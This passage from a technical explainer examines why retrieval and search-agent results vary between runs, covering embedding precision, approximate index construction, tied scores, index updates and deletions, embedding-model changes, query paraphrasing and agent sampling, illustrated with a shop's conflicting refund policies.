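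Changing the format from FP32 did move the vectors, by a distance of 0.00041 for TF32, 0.00057 for FP16 and 0.0063 for BF16. Wang and Tallent did not report how these shifts affected the lists of retrieved passages, but the refund example gives a sense of their scale. The 2024 policy led the 2026 policy by 0.0015 in that example, and the two could not change places unless the query moved by at least 0.00175.

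Changing the query from FP32 to FP16 moves it only a third of that distance, so the policies can't swap places. If the shop also re-embedded its passages in FP16, all three vectors would move. A drift of 0.00057 turns a unit vector by about 0.033 degrees. The 2024 policy is 24.8 degrees from the query and the 2026 policy is 25 degrees from it, a difference of 0.2 degrees. In the worst case, the query turns towards the 2026 policy, that policy turns towards the query, and the 2024 policy turns away. The difference then shrinks by four times 0.033, or 0.13 degrees, so the 2024 policy still ranks higher.

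BF16 can reverse the ranking. Its drift is 3.6 times the safe distance, so the 2026 policy would rank first if the query moved straight towards it.

In practice, this is unlikely. If the BF16 drift moved the query in a random direction in the 768 dimensions of a BGE or E5 embedding, it would typically change the margin by about 0.0002, far less than 0.0015. Even if the embeddings of both policies also moved at random, the typical change would be about 0.0004. Rounding errors are not perfectly random, but there is no reason to expect them to favour one policy over the other. A larger worry is that the drift for a particular query may be well above the single distance Wang and Tallent give for each pair of formats.

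Changing the format is also not a strict repeat, because the shop would have changed its configuration. Under a strict repeat, the vector moves because of the batch. With FP32, the movement is negligible. With FP16, if every number in a 1,024-number embedding changed by the maximum of 0.0001, the query would move by 0.0032. In the worst case, that is enough to reverse the order of the policies, but a move of that length in a random direction would hardly ever do so. With dynamic INT8, a change of 0.03 in one number would move the query 17 times the safe distance. In 384 dimensions, a random move of that length would put the 2026 policy first about one time in eight.

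### Where chance enters the four search methods

Exact search involves no random choices because it scores every passage. Only ties or rounding in the scores could change the list. In FAISS, the open-source library that Wang and Tallent tested, an index searched this way is called a flat index.

An inverted-file index, or IVF, sorts the passages into groups before any search. The program picks some starting points, usually at random, and assigns each passage to the nearest one. It then moves each point to the average position of its group and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. A search compares the query with the centres of the groups and looks only in the nearest few. If the 2026 refund policy is in a group that isn't searched, the search will miss it, however high its score would have been. Different starting points may produce different groups, so the same search might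 find the policy after the index is rebuilt.

HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world) links each passage to some of its neighbours and searches by following the links. It arranges the passages in layers. The bottom layer contains all of them, and a random draw decides the highest layer in which each one appears, with very few reaching the top. A search starts in the top layer, moves to linked passages that are closer to the query, and goes down a layer when there are none. In the bottom layer, it keeps a list of the best candidates so far and stops when it has followed the links of every passage on the list.

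To add a passage to such a graph, the program searches for it among the passages already there, links it to some of those it found along the way, and removes links from any passage that now has too many. The links therefore depend on the order of insertion as well as on the random draw. *ParlayANN* (Manohar, Dhulipala and colleagues, 2023) describes another source of chance in programs that save time by inserting passages in several parallel threads, as many do. A thread locks a passage while it edits that passage's links, and the other threads have to wait. Tiny differences in timing determine which thread goes first, so two builds from the same data may produce different graphs, even with the same random seed (the number that determines a program's random draws).

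The ParlayANN library avoids the race by inserting passages in batches that double in size, up to 2% of the collection. It selects each new passage's links from the graph as it stood at the end of the previous batch, so the timing of the threads doesn't affect the links and rebuilds are repeatable. On a test set of a million vectors, the query speed of one index built this way was within 1% of that of an index built one vector at a time, at the same accuracy. *GPU-Accelerated ANNS* (2026) notes that this method also removes the queues of threads that form around the most central points in a graph.

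Locality-sensitive hashing, or LSH, replaces each embedding with a short code. In a common version, the program draws a number of random directions and records in one bit, for each direction, whether the embedding points towards it or away from it. The program treats the passages whose codes share the most bits with the query's code as the closest. Two vectors at an angle of θ degrees differ on any one bit with probability θ/180. In the refund example, this probability is 13.8% for the 2024 policy and 13.9% for the 2026 policy. With 64 bits, each policy would differ from the query on about nine bits, give or take three, so the random directions mostly determine which policy ranks higher.

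In all these methods, the random choices happen while the index is being built. An approximate search of a saved index can miss a passage, but it should miss the same passage every time it gets the same vector. Rebuilding the index can change which passages the search misses.

How much two builds can differ depends on their recall, the share of the true k nearest passages that a search finds. If both builds have an average recall of r, their lists must share at least 2r − 1 of their passages on average. Two builds with 95% recall could therefore disagree on an average of up to one passage in ten, and two with 99% recall on up to one in fifty. Manohar and colleagues reached 99% recall on collections of up to a billion vectors, so separately built indexes can agree closely if their owners are willing to use the extra computation that thorough searches need.

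### ReproRAG's perfect repeats

Wang and Tallent tested whether FAISS indexes return the same lists when rebuilt. Their standard set-up used 100,000 documents and 1,000 queries from MS MARCO, a public search dataset, on a computing cluster at Texas A&M University. They computed and stored the embeddings once, then built each type of index and ran the queries five times. Two flat indexes, an IVF index, two HNSW indexes and an LSH index all returned the same passages in the same order in every run. Searches on a GPU also returned identical results.

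This is good evidence against the common belief that approximate search is random in itself. It applies less to the shop's situation, because Wang and Tallent used fixed random seeds for these results, so every build had the same starting points, layers and directions. They also used stored embeddings, so the query vector could not change. Their software can draw new seeds from the clock, which would show how much the lists depend on those choices, but the published index results don't include that comparison.

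They also fixed the number of threads. If they used only one, no race between threads could occur while they built the HNSW indexes. If they used several, the graphs may have differed slightly but still led to the same passages.

Five runs are also too few to reliably detect a problem that affects a whole run, such as a job landing on different hardware. If such a problem altered one run in five on average, all five runs would still agree about a third of the time. The embedding tests have a similar weakness because they repeated the same work under the same conditions, without varying the batch size. Even a test that varies batch size can mislead. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), batch size did not affect a small language model on 512-token inputs. On 384-token inputs, batches of 8 and 16 changed the model's internal scores at more than half of the steps, while a batch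 of 32 changed none.

In the earlier *Mid-Term Report* on the same project, Baiqiang wrote that the same retrieval code could return passages in a different order, or even different passages, when run on a GPU instead of an ordinary processor. Baiqiang calls this the most significant source of variation but gives no figures. It is consistent with the perfect repeats in the later tests, which compared each machine only with itself. In *Final Report*, Baiqiang describes FAISS as perfectly reproducible "out-of-the-box", though only when factors such as random seeds "were controlled". The two statements may be compatible because, according to the mid-term report, FAISS seems to manage its own seeds by default.

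A team that runs FAISS on one machine without changing the settings can therefore expect the same search to return the same list. Wang and Tallent also found that adding documents or changing the embedding model altered the lists considerably, but a search run after either change is a different search.

### Shards and replicas

Large collections often don't fit on one machine, so a database may divide the passages into shards, each on its own machine. Each machine searches its shard and returns the best candidates, and one machine merges them into the final list. Wang and Tallent built such a system on four machines and tried three ways of dividing the documents, one of them random but with a fixed seed. They tested each with flat, IVF, HNSW and LSH indexes. Each of the 12 combinations returned the same lists in every run.

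The system was designed to be repeatable. No machine could start searching until all four had finished building, and a single machine merged the results by their true similarity scores. A commercial service may be built to return results quickly, even if they are incomplete. If it stops waiting for a slow shard, the passages on that shard drop out of the list, and they may reappear when the person in finance repeats the search a minute later.

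Replicas are full copies of an index, which let a service handle more queries and survive the loss of a machine. If the service copies the finished index to each machine, all the replicas contain the same links or groups. If each machine builds its own HNSW graph in parallel, the graphs may differ, and the results of a query may depend on which replica receives it. Manohar and colleagues write that this can be a serious problem for replication and crash recovery, and cite vector databases such as Pinecone and Weaviate as systems with such needs. ReproRAG's test did not include replicas, so its perfect scores don't show how often replicas return different results.

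### Tied scores

When two passages have the same score, the software has to pick an order, and low-precision formats produce many such ties. Between 0.5 and 1, BF16 can represent only multiples of about 0.0039. If the shop's software computes its scores in BF16, it rounds both 0.9078 and 0.9063 to 0.90625, and the two refund policies tie for second place. With k = 2, the agent receives only one of them. Many programs keep whichever passage comes first in storage, which would probably be the older page, so the agent would get the 60-day rule every time. In FP16, the steps are eight times smaller, so the scores stay distinct.

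In *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval*, Yang, Jang and colleagues (2025) measured how much such ties matter. They ran two embedding models and three rerankers in BF16 on 717 Wikipedia search queries with 100 candidate passages each. They then calculated the best and worst ranking quality that reordering the tied passages could produce, using a standard measure that runs from 0 to 100. The gap was 1.9 points for one embedding model and 4.6 for the other. It reached 25.6 points for one reranker, which converts its outputs to probabilities between 0 and 1 and so gives many passages the same few scores.

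The remedy takes little extra computation. Yang and colleagues left the models in BF16 and switched only the final scoring step to FP32. The gap fell to zero for both embedding models and to 1.1 points for the worst reranker. The scores no longer tie, although, as they acknowledge, the embeddings can still vary with the batch.

Higher precision can't separate two copies of the same text. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis found exact duplicates in ArguAna, a collection of debating arguments. For 18 of the 420 queries they examined with BGE-M3, the document marked as relevant tied with an identical copy that wasn't. An agent that receives the other copy reads the same words, so the tie doesn't harm the answer, but the different document number in the log could confuse an auditor.

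If the software breaks ties by storage order, it ranks tied passages the same way each time until something changes that order, as rebuilding the index can. Merging results from several shards can also change the order of tied passages if the software ranks them by which shard returned its results first.

### How often repeats fail in practice

A repeat fails only if the disturbance is larger than the margin, so it matters how wide margins usually are. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis measured them in five public collections, as the difference in angle between the correct passage and its closest competitor. The median was between 2.1 and 7.4 degrees, depending on the collection and the model. On questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, 5% of the margins were below 0.6 degrees with BGE-M3 and below 0.8 with MiniLM. The 0.2 degrees between the shop's two policies would be unusually narrow, but it is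 plausible for two versions of one rule.

Margins small enough for FP32 rounding to matter are rare. Excluding exact duplicates, at most 1.2% of queries in any collection had a margin below 0.04 degrees, and the actual rounding differences appear to be even smaller. These figures cover only queries for which the correct passage ranked first, and they measure only the margin for first place. The shop needs to know the margin for the last place on the list, which is probably narrower because passages further down a ranking tend to have more similar scores.

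If a team keeps the same index and runs its own embedding model in FP32 or FP16 on the same machine, a repeated query should almost always return the same list. A different list becomes much more plausible if the embedding model uses dynamic INT8 on a busy server, or if a hosted provider's vectors vary as much as the worst forum report suggests. It is also plausible if someone has rebuilt an approximate index without fixing the seeds and the insertion order, or if the second query reaches a separately built replica.

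An agent that searches several times is more likely to get a different list than these figures suggest. If each search had a 0.5% chance of returning a different list, a run of ten searches would have about a 5% chance of at least one difference. The agent also writes each new query after reading the previous results, so a single changed passage can lead it to search for something else, and from then on the two runs are no longer repeating the same queries.

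## How results change as the collection and the model change

A repeated search usually returns the same list because nothing has changed between the two runs. But the person in finance is asking a month after the refund, and by then the shop may have added, rewritten or deleted pages, or switched to a new embedding model. Any of these changes can alter what the agent's query returns, often by far more than rounding does.

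### New passages push old ones out

Adding a passage doesn't change the scores of those already in the index, but if it scores higher than the last one on the list, it replaces that passage. Suppose the shop publishes a page on how it pays refunds, and the page's embedding lies at 8 degrees in the two-dimensional example. The page scores 0.9903 and ranks first. With k = 2, the agent's query now returns this page and the one on starting a return, but neither of the policies, though both are still in the collection.

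Wang and Tallent measured this displacement with ReproRAG. They indexed about 7,920 documents, ran 100 queries and kept the top 50 results for each. They then added about 1,980 documents to the index, without rebuilding it, and ran the queries again. On average, 79% of the original results remained in the top 50 with HNSW, 81% with IVF and 80% with LSH. Kendall's tau was 1.000 for all three, so the documents that remained kept the same order.

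Both results are expected. After the addition, 80% of the documents (7,920 of 9,900) were old. If the new documents resemble the old ones, about 40 of the 50 places should go to old documents. Those 40 must come from the original list, because additions can only push old documents down.

Chance also explains most of the variation between queries. With HNSW, the overlap ranged from 0.64 to 0.92. Wang and Tallent conclude that some queries are much more sensitive to new data than others. But if each place in the results had a 0.8 probability of holding an old document, the overlap would have a standard deviation of 0.057, and 100 queries would typically range from about 0.66 to 0.94.

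The tau had to be 1.000 as well, because old passages keep their scores, and therefore their order, as long as their vectors and the query's vector stay the same. But in keyword search, new documents can change which words are rare, which changes BM25's weights, so a hybrid search may reorder old passages when documents are added.

The shop can't use the 80% as a forecast, because real additions are rarely spread evenly across subjects. A thousand new pages about shoe sizes would probably not change the results for the refund query, but one page about refunds changed half of them. Anyone who can write to the collection can therefore influence what the search returns.

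### Edits that reach the index late

*Enhancing HNSW Index for Real-Time Updates* (Xiao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) points out that an index handles an edit as a deletion followed by an insertion. Suppose the shop had edited its 2024 page in place, changing 60 days to 30. Embedding models often capture numbers poorly, so the page's new vector would probably be close to the old one, and the page would keep roughly the same rank. An auditor who compared only document numbers would see two identical lists, even though the rule had changed.

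An edit also takes time to reach the index. A program has to notice the change, cut the page into passages, embed them and replace the old ones. Until it does, the search returns the old text, even though the page shows the new version. If the shop changes its policy at 9 a.m. and updates the index at midnight, its agent could approve refunds under the old rule for 15 hours. The person in finance needs to know when both the page and the index changed to find out which rule the agent could have read.

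The agent can also retrieve the 2024 policy after the shop takes it off its website, if the deletion hasn't reached the index. The shop can catch this automatically by comparing the indexed text with the current pages. That comparison won't catch a policy that is still online but no longer in force, because the two copies match.

### Deletions that hide other pages

With exact search, a deletion only moves the lower-ranked passages up. If the shop deletes the 2024 policy, the 2026 policy takes second place. In a graph index such as HNSW, a deletion can also remove the links that lead a search to other passages.

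Suppose the only link to the 2026 policy comes from the 2024 policy. If the 2024 policy is deleted and a new passage takes its place, the program chooses new links for the neighbouring passages and may leave the 2026 policy with no links to it. No search can then reach the 2026 policy, however well it matches the query. Xiao and colleagues tested this by deleting and reinserting 5% of a set of image vectors about 3,000 times. By the end, 3 to 4% of the vectors were unreachable and recall had fallen by about 3%. More thorough searches did not reverse the loss. But the test replaced the equivalent of the whole collection 150 times, and few help collections will ever change that much.

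Careless deletion can reduce accuracy much sooner. In *How Should We Evaluate Data Deletion in Graph-Based ANN Indexes?*, Yamashita, Amagata and Matsui (2025) replaced a fifth of an index of 500,000 image vectors at each step. They measured accuracy as how often the ten results included the true nearest vector. The fastest method only marks vectors as deleted and leaves them out of the results. Its accuracy fell with every step and stayed above 0.84 for only one step. When they removed the vectors and their links, accuracy levelled off at about 0.816. Rebuilding the index restored the original accuracy but took more computation.

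Results on other data also suggest that the loss depends on maintenance. *Graph-based Nearest Neighbors with Dynamic Updates via Random Walks* (2025) describes a test on several datasets, including text embeddings from MPNet and MiniLM, that deleted 80% of the points in small steps. Recall fell fastest when the program didn't repair the graph. *Mycelium-Index* (2026) reports a recall of 0.442 for an unrepaired graph after 40% turnover, when 22% of its links led to deleted items. The paper's own index, which repairs its links, reached 0.684, which is still poor. *MERIT* (2026) reports much better results for its own deletion method, with stable recall even when an update replaced half the vectors.

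These figures are all averages. *Per-Query Recall Guarantees for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Dynamic Vector Databases* (2026) notes that the usual graph and IVF indexes don't guarantee recall for any individual query. An index with 95% recall could therefore miss the 2026 policy every time the agent asks about refunds. A shop with a few thousand pages can avoid this by using exact search.

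### Documents cut up differently

If the shop changes how it cuts documents into passages, it must embed every passage again, even if no document has changed. Suppose the 2024 policy used to be one passage and the new settings split it into three overlapping ones. Two of those could fill both places on the list and push out the 2026 policy. If the new settings make passages longer instead, the sentence about 60 days might share a passage with several paragraphs on warranties. That passage's vector would represent both subjects, so its score against a refund query would probably fall.

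Re-cutting also makes drift harder to measure. If the new passages have new numbers, the old and new lists share no numbers, so their overlap is zero even if both contain the same sentences. An auditor would have to compare the documents or the stretches of text within them instead.

### Permissions and filters

Many systems record who may read each passage and return only those the searcher is allowed to see. If the person in finance can read an internal memo on refund exceptions that the customer-service agent could not, a new search under the finance account could return the memo in place of a page the agent saw. Permissions also change, so even a search under the agent's own account might return a different list a month later.

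Results also depend on whether the software filters pages before or after ranking them. Suppose the shop marks the 2024 policy as superseded and excludes superseded pages from its searches. If the software filters first, the top two results are the page on starting a return and the 2026 policy. If it ranks first, it picks the page on starting a return and the 2024 policy, then removes the 2024 policy, so the agent receives only one page, which doesn't contain the refund rule.

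Yamashita and colleagues warn that vectors marked as deleted but not removed can have the same effect. If enough of them accumulate, filtering the results can leave nothing. Fetching more than k candidates before filtering helps, but a strict filter may remove those too.

### Why a new model needs a new index

An embedding model's coordinates have no fixed meaning. Applying the same rotation to every vector leaves all the cosine similarities unchanged. Two models could therefore produce the same similarity score for every pair of texts and still give the same text completely different vectors. *Orthogonal Low Rank Embedding Stabilization* (2025) describes this problem in recommender systems, where each retraining produces embeddings that are incompatible with the previous ones.

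Suppose the shop's new model turns every vector by 60 degrees but keeps the similarities between them the same. If the shop embeds all its pages again with the new model, the search returns the same list as before. If it uses the new model only for queries, the agent's query moves to 60 degrees and the pages stay where they were. The page on shipping times, at 70 degrees, then comes first with a score of 0.985. The 2026 policy is second with 0.819, and the 2024 policy is last with 0.091.

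The search software may not detect that the vectors came from different models. Vectors of different lengths can't be compared, so the software should report an error, but if the lengths match, it will return a normal-looking list. *Cross-Version Compatibility of TESSERA Embeddings Through Lightweight Translation* (2026) describes the same danger with satellite data. Every release of the TESSERA model produces embeddings of 128 numbers, so a classifier trained on one release accepts embeddings from another without warning.

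Training the same model further can make its new query embeddings incompatible with passages it embedded earlier. Goswami, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Query Drift Compensation*, found this mismatch on earlier datasets after training a text embedding model on one dataset after another. Embedding the old documents again with the updated model removes the mismatch, but the results in their tests were still poor. They think the extra training had moved the queries and the documents by different amounts.

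### Searching while the shop changes models

Re-embedding hundreds of millions of documents can take days, so engineers have looked for ways to keep using the old index in the meantime. One is an adapter, a small function that maps the new model's query embeddings into the old model's embedding space. *Drift-Adapter* (Vejendla, 2025) reports that adapters recovered 95 to 99% of the recall of a full re-embedding on three text datasets.

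Vejendla used documents rather than questions as queries, and counted a result as correct if the new model would also have returned it. Vejendla also reports, for comparison, that new queries on the old index kept 59 to 72% of the recall without an adapter, which looks odd. Recall should be almost zero when the two models' coordinates are unrelated, and the old model's vectors have 384 numbers while the new model's have 768, so they can't be compared directly.

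Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a more useful test in *When the Bill Falls*. They used real search questions with human-labelled answers to compare using an adapter with keeping the old model. In an upgrade from MiniLM to BGE on a million passages, the old model found 83.4% of the relevant passages in its top ten, the new model found 88.1%, and a simple adapter found only 41.2%. Across 15 pairs of models and several types of adapter, adapters beat the old model for only one pair, by at most 0.0044. This is good evidence that a team should test an adapter against the old model before relying on it.

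Window re-ranking worked much better. The old index picks 50 candidates for each query, and the new model embeds and rescores them. In the same upgrade, the method came within 0.0023 of the new model's recall after re-embedding 26.4% of the collection. But it only postpones the rest of the work. Zhao and colleagues stress that the shop can't retire the old index until it has embedded every passage with the new model.

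Window re-ranking also makes past searches harder to explain. The system searches both the old index's candidates and the passages it has already re-embedded, so a passage that the old model ranks 51st can appear only if an earlier query or a background job has re-embedded it. Two identical queries an hour apart could return different lists even if nobody had edited a page or changed a setting.

### How much two models agree

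Even after the shop has re-embedded everything, the new model may rank the pages differently than the old one did. Wang and Tallent compared three models on the same 5,000 documents and 100 queries. They used exact search in FP32, so neither the index nor the number format could cause the differences. The table gives the average agreement between the top-50 lists.

| Models compared | Overlap | Rank-biased overlap | Kendall's tau |
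|---|---|---|---|
| BGE and E5 | 0.540 | 0.570 | 0.384 |
| BGE and Qwen | 0.454 | 0.486 | 0.338 |
| E5 and Qwen | 0.432 | 0.474 | 0.322 |

Two models therefore shared only about half their results. Even among the shared documents, a tau of 0.32 to 0.38 means that they ranked only about two in three pairs in the same order. Wang and Tallent call these correlations statistically insignificant, which may be true of many individual queries, but an average of 0.32 over 100 queries is very unlikely to be chance. The overlap is also well above the roughly 1% expected from two random lists of 50 documents.

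The figures for Qwen may understate how closely models trained for retrieval agree. Wang and Tallent say they used Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a general language model, rather than one of the Qwen3-Embedding models trained for retrieval. This doesn't affect the agreement between BGE and E5, which were both trained for retrieval.

An earlier study, *Beyond Benchmarks* (Caspari, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2024), suggests that agreement is even lower in larger collections. It compared the top-10 lists of 19 embedding models on five public datasets, and most pairs of models had a Jaccard similarity below 0.5. For the same versions of BGE and E5 that Wang and Tallent used, the similarity was 0.28 (an overlap of roughly 0.44) on a collection of 5,000 scientific documents and 0.14 (roughly 0.25) on one of 171,000.

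Collection size is a plausible cause, because a larger collection usually has more passages with nearly equal scores around the cut-off. But the two collections also differ in subject, and each figure is an average over only 25 queries. Caspari and colleagues suggest that if the trend continues, two models searching millions of passages might return almost entirely different short lists.

### Whether a different list is a worse one

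Low agreement doesn't mean either model is wrong. Several passages may state the same rule, and a list of ten often contains one passage that answers the question and nine that merely resemble it. If two models' lists share only the passage that answers the question, their overlap is 0.1, but an agent could do its job equally well with either list.

The results from Zhao and colleagues fit this explanation. On a million passages, BGE's top ten contained 88.05% of the relevant passages and E5's contained 87.96%, yet 11% of E5's top ten were outside BGE's top 50. Across ten pairs of text models, 11 to 29% of one model's top ten were outside the other's top 50, while their recall differed by at most 4.7 percentage points.

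However, these recall figures are based on sparse labels. Most questions have about one labelled answer, so an unlabelled passage counts as irrelevant even if it is just as good. In seven of the ten pairs, the new model scored higher when it could choose only from the old model's top 50 than when it searched the whole collection. Zhao and colleagues think missing labels are the most likely reason. The scores also don't measure whether the other nine passages are harmless or contradict the correct one, as happens with the shop's two policies.

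Models with nearly equal averages can also give very different results for individual questions. BGE and E5 each missed about 12% of the relevant passages. Switching between them would make little difference if they missed the same passages, but would move about 24% of the relevant passages into or out of the top ten if they missed entirely different ones. Before changing models, the shop should therefore run its agent's refund queries on the new model and check whether the 2026 policy is still in the top ten.

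## How wording changes what is found

Even if the shop had kept the same pages, index and embedding model since the refund, the person in finance could get a different list by wording the query differently from the agent. The agent may also word its queries differently each time it runs.

### Why a few words move the query so far

An embedding model computes a query's vector from all of the query's tokens, so changing any word usually changes the vector. Contrastive training moves a question's vector towards the vectors of passages that answer it, but the usual loss doesn't require two phrasings of the same question to have the same vector. For example, "money back" and "refund" may have similar vectors, but the vector for "money back" may be slightly closer to those of pages about price guarantees than the vector for "refund" is.

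A typing error can harm retrieval more. If a model has a single token for "refund", its tokenizer splits "refnud" into fragments that appeared mostly in other words during training, so the query's vector depends largely on the rest of the query. Keyword search finds no match for the misspelled word.

Adding detail to a query moves its embedding towards other subjects. If a customer writes "I bought running shoes for my son's birthday and want a refund", the embedding has to represent shoes and birthdays as well as the refund, and may move towards a page on shoe sizes. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025) tests this kind of added detail and random typing errors, and *RARE* (2025) tests synonyms and changes of grammar.

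Changing the query's language can combine all these effects. A model trained mainly on English may split a Spanish query into fragments. A multilingual model should place translations near each other, but words in two languages rarely have exactly the same meaning. Spanish "devolución" can mean returning goods or refunding money, so the model might place a query that uses it closer to the shop's page on starting a return.

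Rewording a query probably moves its embedding much further than rounding errors do. Two unit vectors with a cosine of 0.99 are 0.14 apart, and many paraphrases are likely to be further apart than that. A distance of 0.14 is about 250 times the drift that Wang and Tallent measured when they switched from FP32 to FP16, and 80 times the movement that could swap the shop's two policies in the ranking. Rewording can also move the query straight towards one policy, as adding "current" might if only one of them is marked as current.

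### Five ways to ask the same question

*Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), by researchers at Capital One and the University of Maryland, measures how much paraphrasing a question changes which passages are retrieved. The researchers took questions from six public datasets and had a language model write five paraphrases of each. They searched Wikipedia with every paraphrase, using the same embedding model (E5), and kept the top five passages for each.

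The lists retrieved for two paraphrases had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.27 to 0.52, depending on the dataset. This means that two lists of five passages shared roughly two or three passages, an overlap of about 43 to 69%. Wang and Tallent found overlaps of 43 to 54% between different embedding models, so rewording a question can change the list about as much as replacing the model. The comparison is rough because Wang and Tallent used longer lists and a much smaller collection.

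Some of these changes may be correct, because a paraphrase can alter the question. In an early trial, the language model turned a question about someone's nationality into one about their ethnic background. To prevent this, the researchers showed the language model the correct answer when it paraphrased questions from the four datasets with short answers. On HotpotQA, one of those four, the system gave exactly the right answer to 37.0% of the original questions and 36.4% of the paraphrases. When the correct answer was not shown during paraphrasing, the figure for the paraphrases was 27.4%.

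The researchers did not use the safeguard for the two datasets with long answers, ELI5 and Natural Questions. ELI5 had the lowest similarity, 0.27, which may be partly because some paraphrases changed the meaning of the question. But TriviaQA, which had the safeguard, reached only 0.33, so changes in meaning are unlikely to explain most of the effect.

### The search's share and the language model's share

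A language model's answer can change because the retrieved passages differ or because the question is worded differently. To separate the two effects, the researchers had a model answer each paraphrase twice, once with the passages retrieved for that paraphrase and once with the passages retrieved for the original question. A larger language model judged whether pairs of answers agreed. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

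| Dataset | Jaccard similarity of lists | Answers agree, own passages | Answers agree, same passages | Disagreement removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.33 | 77.8% | 88.5% | 48% |
| HotpotQA | 0.46 | 62.5% | 71.9% | 25% |
| 2Wiki | 0.52 | 65.5% | 76.4% | 32% |
| MuSiQue | 0.37 | 48.2% | 69.7% | 42% |
| ELI5 | 0.27 | 62.8% | 74.2% | 31% |
| Natural Questions | 0.39 | 53.2% | 68.2% | 32% |

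Giving the model the same passages removed between a quarter and a half of the disagreement. The rest came from the language model, which was small and is now old. A current model might be less sensitive to rewording, but that wouldn't change the first column, because the search doesn't use the language model.

A breakdown of Natural Questions gives stronger evidence that retrieving different passages makes answers disagree. For the 31% of questions whose paraphrases retrieved the most different passages, answers agreed 41.5% of the time when each paraphrase used its own passages and 67.0% when all used the same ones. For the 24% whose paraphrases retrieved the most similar passages, the figures were 64.9% and 69.2%. Harder questions are an unlikely explanation for the first group's lower agreement, because its answers agreed almost as often as the second group's when the passages were the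 same. Average accuracy barely changed when questions were paraphrased, so many of the differing answers were presumably about equally good.

Changing even one word of a query can have a large effect on the results. Fu, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *RE-Searcher*, changed search agents' queries by replacing a word with a synonym, adding a keyword or deleting one. They embedded the results from before and after each change, and many pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.6. This shows that the results often moved to a different subject, but not how many passages changed. Adding or deleting a keyword can also change the query's meaning, so the synonym test is the closest of the three to a true paraphrase.

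### When the agent writes the query

Language models usually choose each token with some randomness, which engineers control through a setting called temperature. The shop's agent might therefore search for "refund eligibility period" in one run and "return window" in the next, even if the customer sends the same message.

Fu and colleagues describe an agent that tried the same question twice with different but equally sensible keywords. In one run, the first search turned up the word "plankton", and the agent found the answer with its second search. In the other, the first results were useless, and the agent did not find the answer.

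They also ran several agents twice on 3,197 questions. An agent based on GPT-4o answered 8.3% of the questions correctly in one run but not the other. Agents based on the smaller Qwen2.5 models, which had not been trained to use tools in the same way, answered about as many questions correctly in only one run as in both. These figures probably understate how much the searches varied, because two runs can reach the same answer through different documents.

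At a temperature of 0, the model always chooses the most probable token, but the size of the server's batch can still change which token that is. *ReFold* (2026), which tests ways of shortening an agent's context, reports two runs of each of seven configurations on the same 50 tasks. In six of them, the number of tasks solved changed by at most three between runs. Yet 5 to 11 individual tasks switched between solved and unsolved, and these changes mostly cancelled out.

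In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), Bjarnason and colleagues ran coding agents on 500 programming tasks, ten times in each of six configurations. Repeated runs diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. If a search agent behaves similarly, two of its runs may already differ by the time it writes its first query.

The most extreme result comes from an agent searching the open web. Pykälä and Kaski (2026) sent the same cybersecurity prompt to Google's Deep Research agent ten times in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*. The reports cited a median of 79 web addresses each, but the median Jaccard similarity between two reports' citations was just over 0.01, which means about one or two shared addresses for reports with that many citations. The reports agreed more on the organisations, products and other names they mentioned, with a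 median similarity of 0.12.

Part of this could be drift in the search results. *DR Tulu* (2025) reports that 100 agent queries returned noticeably different Google results when the researchers resent them a week later. But Pykälä and Kaski made all their runs within a short period, so drift is unlikely to be the main cause. They also tested only one prompt, and it was open-ended, so many pages could have supported a reasonable report. The shop's agent has four relevant pages to choose from, so its choices could not vary nearly as much.

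In *Evaluating Stochasticity in Deep Research Agents*, Zhai, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2026) ran an agent ten times on each of 20 questions with definite answers. To reduce the effect of the changing web, they used a search service designed to return the same results for identical queries. Their variation score is 0 if every run cites the same pages and 1 if no two runs share any. The agent scored 0.62, so two runs shared roughly 38% of their citations. This overlap is far greater than Pykälä and Kaski found, probably because fewer pages can help answer a definite question.

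Both studies measured what the agents cited. An agent can read a page without citing it, so citations alone can't show whether two runs retrieved the same passages.

### Twenty searches in a row

Suppose each search in a run has a 0.95 probability of returning the same list when the run is repeated, and the searches are independent. The probability that all 20 searches in a run return the same lists is then 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. It is about 0.60 for ten searches and 0.81 for four. The agent in *DR Tulu* averaged three or four tool calls in training.

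An agent writes each query after reading the earlier results, so its searches are not independent, but the answer of 0.36 doesn't require full independence. The probability that the whole run repeats is the probability that the first search repeats, times the probability that the second repeats given that the first did, and so on. If each of these probabilities is 0.95, their product is 0.36, regardless of what happens in runs that have already diverged.

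Dependence between searches changes how many lists differ. If the searches are independent, one list in 20 would differ on average. If the first difference instead changes the agent's later searches, so that every later list differs too, the average rises to almost eight in 20.

The share of searches that match doesn't determine how many runs repeat in full. Suppose an auditor compares many pairs of 20-search runs and finds that 95% of the searches match. If every mismatch is followed by mismatches for the rest of the run, a few runs that diverge early account for most of the 5% that don't match, and about 91% of runs repeat in full. If a single cause, such as a different version of the embedding model, makes every search in a run mismatch, 95% of runs repeat in full. To estimate the chance of a full repeat, the auditor should count how often a search matches when all the searches before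 it have matched.

Tasks also differ in how often their searches repeat. If searches repeat with probability 0.99 on half of the tasks and 0.91 on the other half, the average is still 0.95, but 48% of runs repeat in full. A shop that mostly handles simple refund questions might see more full repeats than the average suggests, while its hardest cases almost never repeat in full.

Zhai and colleagues tested how differences spread through a run. On another 20 questions, they kept the agent's temperature at 0 except in one part of one step, which was either writing queries, summarising the results or reasoning about what to do next. At a temperature of 0.5, citation variation averaged over the three parts was 0.50 when the randomness entered at the first step, 0.36 at the second and 0.31 at the third. Randomness at all three steps raised it only to 0.53.

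This pattern would be expected if an early difference carries through the rest of the run, since more randomness adds little once two runs have separated. It is strong evidence against treating the searches as independent. The individual figures are less reliable. For example, citation variation fell from 0.38 to 0.29 when the temperature of the second step's summaries was raised from 0.5 to 1.0, probably by chance. By comparison, *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) describes tests with 64 runs per question for most agents.

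Randomness in the reasoning also mattered more than randomness in the queries. At the first step, the citation variation was 0.55 when only the reasoning varied and 0.42 when only the queries did. To get the same searches every time, the shop would therefore have to stabilise the reasoning that determines what the agent looks for, as well as make its choice of query words predictable.

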